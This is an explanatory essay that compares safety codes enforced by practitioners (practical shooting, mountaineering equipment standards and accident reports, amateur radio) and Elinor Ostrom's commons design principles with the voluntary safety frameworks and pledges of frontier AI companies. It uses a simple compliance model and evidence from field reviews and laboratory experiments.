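# Safety norms enforced by practitioners without state mandates, and what they teach AI developers

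## Safety codes that members enforce themselves

A self-enforced safety code is a set of safety rules that the participants in an activity write, monitor and enforce themselves, whether or not a law backs them. Competitive shooters have such codes, and mountaineers and amateur radio operators have looser ones. People can die in all three pursuits, and other participants, not police or inspectors, do most of the everyday work of preventing deaths. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found related arrangements among farmers and fishers who shared water or fishing grounds, and used them to derive eight design principles for rules that last. The companies that train the most capable AI models also work largely under safety rules they wrote themselves. How much of the older communities' experience applies to these companies is an open question, and the answer depends on which parts of a code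 they have.

A self-enforced code is easy to confuse with a state mandate, which is a legal duty to follow a safety rule, with state penalties for anyone who does not. The two can cover the same conduct at the same time, but the people who write and enforce a mandate answer to the public rather than to the membership.

A company that writes its own safety policy binds only itself and can revise the policy when it chooses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eight revised versions since then. Some of those revisions may well be improvements, but Anthropic needed nobody else's agreement to make them, whereas a pistol shooter who wants to change a match rule has to persuade an elected board.

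Many people shape etiquette, and it is usually unwritten. A climber who steps on a stranger's rope will be scolded but face no further penalty. The line between etiquette and a code is blurry, since a community that begins to write down its manners and turn away people who ignore them has started to build a code.

### Three communities

Organised target shooting has the fullest code of the three. The United States Practical Shooting Association (USPSA) holds matches in which competitors draw, run, reload and fire full-power handguns against the clock. It has about 40,000 members and more than 775 affiliated clubs, according to its *2025 Annual Issue* (2025). The clubs choose their own leaders but share one rule book. Members in each of eight areas elect a director every four years, and the directors make policy. Two trained range officers supervise each shooter and can stop them. The officers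 are volunteers who also compete, often at the same match. A pistol must stay unloaded and holstered unless its owner is shooting or working on it in the safety area. Competitors are disqualified immediately if they break that rule or point a gun, loaded or not, at anyone. USPSA credits this strictness for what it calls an exemplary safety record, but that is its own assessment. The code also covers few target shooters. Leonard (2025), in *Target Shooting in the United States*, put the number of Americans who shot at targets in 2021 at 47 million, counting air guns and informal shooting, so USPSA's members amount to fewer than one in a thousand.

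Mountaineering is much less formal. In most ranges, anyone may climb a peak without an exam, club membership or permission. Clubs teach safety practices, and partners check that they are followed. Climbers are expected to tie in properly, inspect each other's knots before leaving the ground, and turn back at the agreed hour. The International Climbing and Mountaineering Federation sets standards for ropes and other equipment, and the American Alpine Club has published yearly accident reports since 1948. No official can ban a reckless climber from a mountain, but other climbers may eventually refuse to be their partners. Until then, the people on the same rope are the most exposed to the recklessness.

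Amateur radio operators build and run their own stations to experiment, talk to each other and communicate in emergencies when other networks fail. The hazards are less obvious than those of shooting or climbing, but amplifiers hold lethal voltages, antennas can fall on power lines, and a strong signal on the wrong frequency can drown out a call for help. Operators need a government licence, but the licence leaves much to custom. National societies publish band plans, which are largely voluntary and set out which kinds of transmission belong on which frequencies. Anyone with a receiver can hear who is ignoring them.

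State involvement varies widely among these groups, so "without state mandates" is a matter of degree. Radio has the most, because an operator who loses the licence loses the right to transmit. Shooting is in the middle. American law restricts who may own a gun, and a shooter who carelessly injures someone can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, but the duty to keep an unloaded pistol in its holster between turns comes from the sport's rule book. Other countries regulate shooting more heavily. In Great Britain, for example, a shooter needs a police certificate to own a rifle. Mountaineering has the least state involvement. Some parks limit permits, France licenses professional guides, and public teams rescue injured climbers in many places, but the law sets almost no safety rules for how amateurs climb.

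### The frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though the cutoff varies by definition. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets a fixed computing threshold instead. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the most demanding duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

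By either test, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, is much smaller than a shooting association. It had six member firms when it drew up its *Membership* page: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the same six and gives the conditions of entry. A firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The list did not include xAI, which trains frontier models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, or Nvidia, which is better known for the chips that most of the others depend on.

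Since 2023 these companies have made voluntary commitments, both in joint pledges and in their own policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats the two as one case of self-governance. When studying codes, it helps to separate them, because a pledge signed by several rivals has different authors from a policy written by one firm.

The joint pledges began in July 2023, when seven firms agreed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September. In Seoul in May 2024, a more international group of sixteen companies went further. It included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab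 Emirates, Mistral AI from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a further accord at the White House in September 2026.

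A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers covered most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eleven contained measures against the theft of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight for halting its development. All twelve mentioned some form of accountability, such as board or third-party oversight.

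Companies make the third kind of commitment through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 in parallel statements, including Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Of all the commitments, this is the most similar to climbers' sharing of accident reports, although the information is shared among member firms, while the climbers' reports are open to anyone.

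| Company | White House pledges, July 2023 | Seoul pledges, first signatories, May 2024 | Own framework by December 2025 | Forum member, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
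| Nvidia | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in every column.

The word "voluntary" needs qualifying here, as it does for shooters, because Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Frameworks that began as promises now have some legal force for these developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

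### A simple model of compliance

Why would anyone obey a rule that no police officer enforces? A small piece of arithmetic is enough to compare a shooting range with an AI company. Suppose that a member weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected cost, and breaks it when

G > pS + qh

G is what the member gains from the breach, such as seconds off a stage or weeks off a release date. The chance of being caught is p, and S is the penalty that follows. The economist Gary Becker built his 1968 analysis of crime on the same pairing of a probability with a punishment. Even without enforcement, the member risks a loss, because the breach raises the chance of an accident by q, and h is the part of the harm that falls on the member who broke the rule.

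Each part of a safety code affects this expression. Monitoring raises p, and sanctions set S. Shared risk, meaning that the rule-breaker or those able to stop the breach would also suffer from the accident, makes h large. Rule-making determines what counts as a breach. A state can add its own penalty or make detection more likely.

Two invented cases show how differently the sum can come out. The numbers are in arbitrary units and measure nothing real.

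| | Shooter | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach, G | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of being caught, p | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Penalty, S | 20 | 50 |
| Added chance of an accident, q | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harm to the rule-breaker, h | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected penalty, pS | 18 | 10 |
| Expected harm to the rule-breaker, qh | 10 | 10 |
| Total expected cost | 28 | 20 |
| Outcome | complies | breaks the rule |

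The shooter stands to gain 10 and lose 28 by breaking the rule, and so complies. Without the range officers, p falls to zero and the expected loss drops to 10, which equals the gain. In this example, fear of an accident alone would leave the shooter indifferent, and the officers make compliance the better choice.

The developer stands to gain 100 and to lose 20. If H, the harm that the accident would do to everyone, is 1,000,000, then the expected harm to the world is qH, or 10,000, a hundred times the developer's gain. This doesn't change the developer's decision, because the developer's calculation includes only h, not H.

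Perfect monitoring alone would not make the developer comply, because with p at 1 and the penalty still 50, the expected cost is 60. If detection stays at 0.2, either the penalty has to rise ninefold, to 450, or h has to rise to 9,000, which is less than one per cent of H. On these numbers, a company that bore that share of the total damage would have reason to comply without any change in policing. Other numbers would give other answers, and nobody has good estimates of q for a frontier model, so the example shows which variables could change the developer's decision but not how much they would have to change.

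The sum also treats G as fixed, which makes the situation look better than it is. Rost argues that when one AI company weakens its safety standards, its competitors face a market incentive to follow, which in this model means that one firm's breach raises the next firm's G.

The largest omission is everything that makes people follow rules without weighing the consequences, most plainly habit. USPSA derives most of its safety rules from four principles of gun handling, including treating every gun as loaded and keeping the finger off the trigger until ready to shoot. Experienced shooters do both without deciding to. Many breaches also happen without any such weighing, as when someone stumbles and swings a muzzle toward the crowd. A penalty can reduce these mistakes only by giving people a reason to practise beforehand.

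Conscience and pride in the craft matter most in explaining who does the watching, which the model cannot explain. A high p requires people to spend their weekends supervising others, and a member who cared only about G, S and h would leave that to somebody else. Yet USPSA's officials are volunteers who take a course and sit a test on the rules every year. Troy McManus, who directs their training, writes in USPSA's annual issue that certification carries "a certain cachet", particularly for an officer known to be calm, knowledgeable and fair.

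One could add these motives as a further deterrent, c, so that a member breaks the rule only when G exceeds pS + qh + c. The hypothetical developer would then comply once c reached 80. In a company, though, conscience belongs to individual employees, so c counts only to the extent that the employees who feel it have a say in the decision.

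## Ostrom's design principles and how well they have held up

In the compliance model, the shooter and the developer each decide alone. In most real groups, whether a rule is worth following depends partly on how many others follow it. Social scientists have studied this problem most closely among people who share pastures, fisheries and canals, and Ostrom's eight principles came out of that work.

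### Hardin's pasture

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described in *Science* a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from the extra grazing, so each herder keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons, and later wrote that the only solutions were private enterprise and socialism. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, collected many similar statements, including the economist Robert Heilbroner's view that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, would have to take control. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes the same choice in older economic and political theory, in which markets provided private goods and a government made self-interested people contribute to everything else.

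Hardin's pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes leaves less for the others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues) gives fisheries, forests and the atmosphere as other examples.

Ostrom restated Hardin's argument as a game between two herders. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. If an official fines every overgrazer 2, a lone overgrazer earns only 9 and two overgrazers lose 2 each, so each herder does better by holding back whatever the other does.

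This is the argument for state control, and it assumes an official who sees everything and costs nothing. Ostrom also considered one who makes mistakes. Suppose that the official fines an overgrazer with probability y and wrongly fines a restrained herder with probability x. Restraint then pays only when

2(y − x) > 1

For fines to deter cheating, the official's chance of fining a cheat must exceed the chance of fining an honest herder by more than 50 percentage points. An official who judges correctly seven times in ten fines 70% of cheats and 30% of honest herders. That gap is only 40 points, so the herders go back to ruining the pasture. In the compliance model's terms, G is 1 and S is 2, and the risk of a mistaken fine cancels part of the deterrent. A distant official may well judge less accurately than neighbours who spend all day on the same hillside.

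Ostrom's larger objection was to treating the prisoner's dilemma as a description of real life. The jailed prisoners cannot change the terms set by the district attorney, but herders who meet every week can change their own rules. Ostrom wanted to know why some groups do this and others don't.

### Water in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery to approve a set of written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, which officials the farmers would elect, and what fines offenders would pay. Many of the customs were already old by then.

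When water is low, which is most of the time, farmers along a channel take it in a fixed order from the head to the tail. Each may take as much as their crops need but may not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water come first.

Farmers do much of the monitoring themselves, unpaid, because the next farmer in line is nearby and wants the current one to finish. Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to a syndic, a chief officer whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. The syndics of seven canals sit as a water court on Thursdays outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide at once, but the syndic of the canal involved does not take part in the decision.

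Books of fines from a similar system at Castellón survive, and they list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8 per cent of the chances. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be just over 3 per cent. The fines were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones.

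### Too many nets at Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, also had good rules but still failed. They worked from the beach with half-mile nets that took at least eight men to haul in, and the beach had room for only two nets at a time. A rotation gave every net its turn at the best spot at dawn. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, whose fieldwork Ostrom drew on, saw no disputes about the order of the nets in two years, though three men were murdered in the village during that time.

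The fishers could not control the number of nets. The rotation had developed when there were about 20. A 1933 law limited the village to the nets then in use, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then raised the price of fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. In the 1960s a local entrepreneur and a rival faction leader each used political contacts to register more, adding 24 nets to the existing 84. Other fishers tried to shut out the newcomers by restarting the rotation before the new nets' turn came. This led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were used. By 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year, although it cost about three times a household's annual income.

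These fishers understood the problem and could see everything that happened on the beach, but they could not keep newcomers out, and the state took the newcomers' side. A group of AI companies that agreed on careful testing would be in a similar position if a new company could train a frontier model without joining them.

### The eight principles

Ostrom looked for what the lasting systems had in common. Their specific rules differed too much to explain their survival, so the design principles describe features of the rules at a more general level:

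1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia, the right to water belongs to particular plots of land.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members who take more also contribute more. The Spanish irrigators who receive the most water pay the largest share of the fees.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them. Valencia's farmers have met for centuries to revise theirs.
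4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them. Japanese villages hired "detectives" to patrol their shared mountain land on horseback.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. A Japanese detective might accept some sake from an occasional offender, but the worst offenders risked banishment.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Valencia's water court meets every week.
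7. Outside governments leave the group free to make its own rules. Canadian officials did not recognise the rules of fishers at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, and Ostrom judged that system fragile.
8. In larger systems, small groups operate inside bigger ones. Nine irrigation associations in the Philippines run their own canals and belong to a federation that maintains the larger works.

In Ostrom's account, these features together make a conditional promise believable. Each member agrees to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do. Monitoring assures members that they are not the only ones complying. A small fine gets someone who slipped once to comply again without alienating them. Cheating can also spread, because each member who cheats gives the others less reason to keep the rules.

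Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that a group needs every item on it. In the book's comparison, no failed system had more than three of the principles. This is only weak evidence for the principles, because Ostrom had drawn them from the successful cases in the same comparison.

### Evidence from the field

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book, most of them about forests, irrigation and fisheries. They drew 77 cases from the detailed studies. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and, where the study gave enough information, whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in total.

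| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Ratio of supporting to opposing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Members can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
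| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Government recognises the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Groups nested in larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

A case supports a principle if the community had the feature and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The principle about who the monitors answer to had the strongest support. Nesting had the weakest support and was the only principle to miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Graduated sanctions, resource boundaries and the right to organise did only slightly better.

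The figures probably overstate the support for the principles somewhat. Cox and colleagues relied on what each study's author reported, and an author who knows that a fishery collapsed may more easily notice which principles were missing. Most studies did not cover every principle, so some rows rest on few cases, and the table cannot show whether principles work in combination. Cause and effect can also run either way. The three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, and Ostrom commented on their manuscript, though they reduced the risk of bias by deferring to the original authors' judgements.

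The review also collected criticisms. Some scholars thought the principles emphasized formal rules too much and trust and family ties too little. Others found that communities cooperated less once they had good access to outside markets, perhaps because they depended less on the shared resource. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups shared a more basic feature than the principles, the vulnerability of their members to one another. If they are right, copying the eight principles into an industry whose members are less vulnerable to one another may achieve little. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete and recommended treating the principles as factors that affect the probability of success.

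### Evidence from the laboratory

Field studies cannot easily separate the effects of talking and punishing, because most communities do both. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) separated them experimentally in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. They let some groups talk, let others fine one another, and let a third set talk once and then fine one another. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the design and results of this experiment and a follow-up.

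Eight people sat at computers and received either 10 or 25 tokens each in every round. A token earned a safe 5 cents if its owner kept it out of a common fund. If the group put a total of X tokens into the fund, the fund produced, in cents,

F = 23X − 0.25X²

and players divided this in proportion to what they had put in. The first few tokens earned far more than 5 cents, but each extra one lowered the return on all the others, much as an extra cow does on a pasture.

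The group earns the most when one more token in the fund adds exactly 5 cents, which happens when 23 − 0.5X = 5, so X = 36. A self-interested player ignores the loss to the other seven and keeps investing until 23 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 5, where x is that player's own investment. With eight identical players, X = 8x, so x = 8 and X = 64. In the 10-token version, each player would then earn 66 cents a round, compared with 91 cents if the group invested 36 tokens.

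| Condition | Share of the maximum gain, 10 tokens | Share of the maximum gain, 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | close to 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | not tested | 39% before costs |
| One discussion, then fines | not tested | 85% before costs, 69% after |
| Group agreed its own rules and fines | not tested | 93% |
| Group did not agree on rules | not tested | 56% |

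The result of −3 per cent means players would have done slightly better by leaving the common fund alone. Fines without discussion raised returns, but the fines and the fees players paid to impose them wiped out the improvement. Some players apparently used fines to take revenge on people they suspected of having fined them.

Most people kept their word, although standard theory predicted that talking would change nothing because nobody could enforce a promise. Players learned only the group's total after each round, not who had broken the agreement, but they scolded the unknown culprit anyway, and this often worked. They broke their promises more often when the temptation was greater, putting in more than they had agreed 5 per cent of the time when they had 10 tokens and 13 per cent when they had 25.

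The 93 per cent result is impressive but comes from only four groups. Researchers invited six groups of experienced players to choose a joint strategy and their own fines, and two did not reach an agreement. The four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment by researchers including Ostrom, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Communication again had more effect than penalties.

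The players knew the formula, so they could work out that 36 tokens was the best total and then only had to trust one another to stick to it. Nobody has such a formula for how much testing makes a frontier model safe, so even AI developers who talk often may disagree about what to promise before the question of trust comes up.

### What a safety rule protects

What shooters or AI developers share when they keep a safety rule is less obvious than what irrigators share, and the answer affects how much of Ostrom's work applies to them.

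One possibility is access to a place. Members of a shooting club all depend on the range, and a landowner or insurer might close it to everyone after one member's accident. A range is easier to manage than a fishery because the club can lock the gate and expel careless members. AI developers can't keep others out of their field this way. A new company needs chips, data and skilled staff, but not permission from the existing developers.

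Public tolerance is closer to a common-pool resource. Ostrom's examples include the waste that a stream can absorb in a year, and the tolerance an industry enjoys is somewhat similar, since it can absorb a certain number of accidents and scandals. No company can keep its rivals from drawing on it, and what one company uses up is no longer there for the rest. The comparison fails on one important point, because a company can preserve public tolerance, at least for a while, by hiding an accident, whereas a farmer cannot refill a canal by hiding a theft of water. A code that companies follow to preserve public tolerance may therefore reward secrecy as well as care.

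The third possibility is freedom from a common disaster, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help. Economists would call this a public good, because one person's safety from the epidemic doesn't leave less for anyone else. Ostrom contrasted fish with a weather forecast in the same way. Ideas about overcrowding and overuse apply to the fish but not to the forecast, though people may be tempted to free-ride on either. A developer that skips expensive tests still benefits from the care its rivals take, just as a farmer who skips canal-cleaning day still gets water.

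Ostrom also limited the 1990 study to situations in which users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. It excluded one-sided pollution and any group that could form a cartel. A shooting match mostly fits these limits, since most of the people in danger are competitors, officials and spectators. Frontier AI does not, because nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm is outside the companies developing it. Ostrom's successful cases are therefore weak evidence that the principles would work for frontier AI, though this doesn't show that they would fail.

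Irrigators and foresters could also tolerate some cheating. During the depression of the 1930s, most people in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally, and witnesses kept quiet because they believed the forest would recover. It did not collapse. The village of Shiwa had less room for error during a severe drought, when one farmer could do great harm by breaking a dike to steal water. The guards were as tempted as everyone else, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. Safety rules for guns and for the most dangerous AI capabilities are more like Shiwa's rules, because a single violation can do great harm, and a compliance rate high enough to protect a forest could still be much too low.

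### Scale, survival and the polycentric reply

Ostrom chose to study groups of between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country. The groups depended heavily on the resource they shared, and their populations had been stable for generations. Farmers expected their grandchildren to work the same plots, so they placed great value on a good reputation and a well-kept canal. Frontier AI developers are few enough to meet in one room, which helps. But they compete to release the next model within months, and some could leave the field or merge with a rival before they benefited from keeping a long-term promise.

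Ostrom chose the cases because they had lasted, so their common features might also have been common among groups that disappeared and left no records. The later review partly addresses this because it includes many failures. In that review, 13 of the 40 communities with nested organisation failed, as did 7 of the 20 with graduated sanctions, so neither feature guaranteed success.

Ostrom's answer to the problem of scale was polycentric governance, in which many authorities with overlapping responsibilities make rules at different levels without central direction. She argued in 1999 that every policy is an experiment that may fail, and that many local groups searching at once may find better rules than one central designer. But she accepted that completely independent local groups would not be enough. Larger bodies would do what small ones do badly, such as settling conflicts between groups,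 gathering scientific knowledge, checking how local systems perform, and regulating global resources.

The reply is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for most of Ostrom's other claims. Nesting, the principle closest to it, had the weakest support in the 2010 review. Cox and colleagues thought several of the principles could plausibly apply at larger scales, but they had not analysed any large systems to test this.

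Polycentric governance also depends on groups surviving one another's mistakes. If the fishers in one bay adopt a bad rule, they may ruin their own catch while those in the next bay watch and learn. AI developers can learn from each other in this way about many things, such as how to test a model or when to delay a release, and their separate safety frameworks are roughly such experiments. But if one framework failed to stop a model from helping someone cause an epidemic, the other developers and their customers would be among the victims.

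## Who is bound, who writes the rules, and how accidents change them

Climbers share many rules, even though nobody controls who can take up mountaineering and nobody is in charge of it. Some rules are so well settled that few climbers think about them, but climbers have fought over others for decades.

### How climbers set equipment standards

The International Climbing and Mountaineering Federation (UIAA) began testing ropes in 1960. It now has 26 standards for equipment such as harnesses, helmets and crampons. Each sets minimum requirements and describes the test a laboratory must use to check them.

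Manufacturers choose whether to apply for the UIAA Safety Label. Under UIAA's *Regulations for existing and potential Safety Label Holders* (2026), a company that wants to label a product must submit a report from an accredited laboratory. It normally needs a new report every year, unless outside auditors already check its production. UIAA can withdraw the label if the product stops meeting the standard or is recalled, and it publishes the withdrawal. A company with one or two labelled products pays 600 euros a year. According to UIAA, more than 70 manufacturers hold over 2,000 labels between them.

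The label is worth having because climbers can't judge a rope's strength by looking at it. But the law also helps explain why the standards have spread. The European Union requires manufacturers to have fall-protection equipment certified, and most UIAA standards now follow European ones, which grew out of earlier UIAA standards.

The UIAA's Safety Commission writes the standards. Its voting members are manufacturers that hold labels and delegates from national climbing federations. Laboratories may attend but not vote. A manufacturer can vote only on matters related to its labelled products, and the manufacturers together always have at least one vote fewer than the delegates. A proposal needs 60 per cent of the votes cast to pass.

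If 20 delegates and 19 manufacturers vote, a proposal needs 24 of the 39 votes to pass. The delegates must win over at least four manufacturers, or the manufacturers at least five delegates, and either side can block a standard if it stays united. This gives both the people who will fall on the ropes and the people who know what a factory can make a real say in how strong the ropes must be.

Agreeing on a standard can be slow. A working group spent five years on a recent one for static ropes, which stretch very little, and needed several meetings just to agree on what it should cover. Meanwhile, climbers were buying ropes thinner than the existing static-rope standard allowed. Manufacturers had these certified as accessory cord, but UIAA explains that the cord standard does not test whether a rope can stop a fall.

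### A death with approved equipment

A via ferrata is a steep route with a steel cable fixed along it. Climbers clip to the cable with two short lanyards joined to a device that absorbs the energy of a fall. On 5 August 2012, a climber near Walchsee in Austria fell several metres and died when both lanyards broke. The lanyards and device had met the UIAA's standard. Their manufacturer investigated and found that heavy use had greatly weakened the lanyards, a danger the standard did not test for.

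UIAA's *Worldwide warning to users of via ferrata sets* (2012) describes the response. Representatives of 16 manufacturers met the national delegates and two laboratories in Bern on 6 September. They decided to add fatigue testing to the standard and to advise users everywhere to check whether their sets were safe. UIAA issued the warning a week later, 39 days after the death.

The new rule took much longer. PlanetMountain's *Second wave of via ferrata set recalls within six months* reported that UIAA announced more recalls in February 2013, this time for sets that used rope friction to absorb a fall. Dave Custer's *UIAA Safety commission tackles via ferrata, bolts and rope standards* described the commission's next meeting, in Chamonix that year. Tests had found an "alarming interaction" between the nylon that gave the lanyards their strength and the elastic fibres beside it, and grit might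 make it worse. The commission and its European counterpart spent a fifth of the meeting on the problem without settling it. UIAA updated its standard in July 2017, almost five years after the accident, to match a new European one, according to the revision history in *Energy Absorbing Systems for Use on Vie Ferrate (Klettersteig)* (2025).

This is close to the best case for learning from an accident. The broken part survived, engineers could reproduce the fault in a laboratory, and competing firms sold similar products that might fail in the same way. Even then, the commission issued its warning quickly only because it didn't have to wait for agreement on a better test.

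The Chamonix meeting also discussed the harder problem of sharp edges cutting ropes. The commission had suspended an earlier standard for cut resistance in 2004. Its new method drops a 120-kilogram steel mass on a rope clamped beside a smooth metal edge and measures how much energy the rope can take. The best ropes withstood 30 per cent more energy than the worst, but Custer expected a natural rock edge to cut all of them. The commission wanted a common measurement so that manufacturers could compare ropes and improve them, perhaps over decades, before anyone could say how much resistance was enough.

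### How accident reports become advice

Equipment standards cannot stop a climber from threading a rope wrongly. To guard against such mistakes, American climbers have relied on the American Alpine Club's yearly accident reports. The club's president, Walter Wood, set up a safety committee in 1947 after news of more than 300 climbing accidents and deaths in Europe, mainly in Switzerland. According to Benjamin Ferris's *The First Twenty-Seven Years* (1990), the first reports often lacked basic facts, so the committee wrote a standard questionnaire for the people involved or their rescuers. The committee tried not to blame anyone, and if two accounts of an accident conflicted, it might print both.

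Climbers, rangers and rescuers still send in accounts, and the editors publish a description of what happened followed by an analysis. Jed Williamson, who edited the reports without pay for 40 years, explained the format to Wilkinson (2015) in *The Surprising Impact of 'Mountaineer's Guide to Death and Disaster'*: "People don't learn from tables; they learn from stories." The people involved in an accident may remain anonymous. More than 5,000 reports are free to read online, according to the American Alpine Club's *Accidents in North American Climbing*.

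Many similar accident reports can also reveal a pattern. When a climber finishes a short route, a partner on the ground often lowers them by letting rope out through a braking device. If the rope is too short, its end slips through the device and the climber falls. In *Know the Ropes*, the mountain guide Mike Poborsky (2013) found that this had caused more than half of the lowering accidents reported in the previous decade. Climbers can prevent it in a few seconds, at no cost, by tying a thick knot in the end of the rope or tying the end to the partner.

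Twelve years later, Valerie Karr's *Know the Ropes* (2025) analysed 20 years of reports and found that missing end knots were still among the most common technical omissions, this time when climbers slid down the rope themselves. In the American Alpine Club's *The Prescription* (2021), even the editor of the reports described being lowered off the end of an unknotted rope after seven years in the job.

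So the reports spread knowledge more reliably than they change habits. Nobody at the foot of a cliff has a range officer's authority, and partners can be too polite to check each other. Karr describes a climber who told his partner that his knot was secure. She did not know that type of knot and did not check it. It came undone, and he fell about 130 feet to his death.

It is hard to establish whether the reports have saved lives. Wilkinson gives 31 deaths in the United States and Canada in 1974, among an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 active climbers, and 25 in 2013, among an estimated 300,000. By these figures, the yearly risk of death fell from at least 1 in 65 to 1 in 12,000. That drop is so steep that the 1974 estimate of climbers was probably much too low. Equipment also improved greatly over those years. Ferris believed that the reports had taught people to climb more safely but admitted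 that data to prove it were "almost impossible to come by". His best evidence was that climbing organisations kept using the reports in training.

Karr found that 43 per cent of the accidents reported since 1948 happened to experienced climbers. This doesn't show whether experience makes climbing safer, because nobody knows what share of the climbing experienced climbers did. Ferris's committee once tried to estimate how much climbing people do by asking clubs and national parks how many days people spent in the mountains. Those rough figures suggested that climbers had accidents about as often as people in other sports but died more often.

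### The fight over bolts

A bolt is a metal anchor that a climber drills into the rock and leaves there. The UIAA has a standard for bolts, and in 2013 it was adding classes for corrosion resistance, so that climbers could choose bolts that might last 50 years even on a sea cliff in Thailand. Climbers easily accept a rule that bolts shouldn't break, but they have never agreed on where bolts should be.

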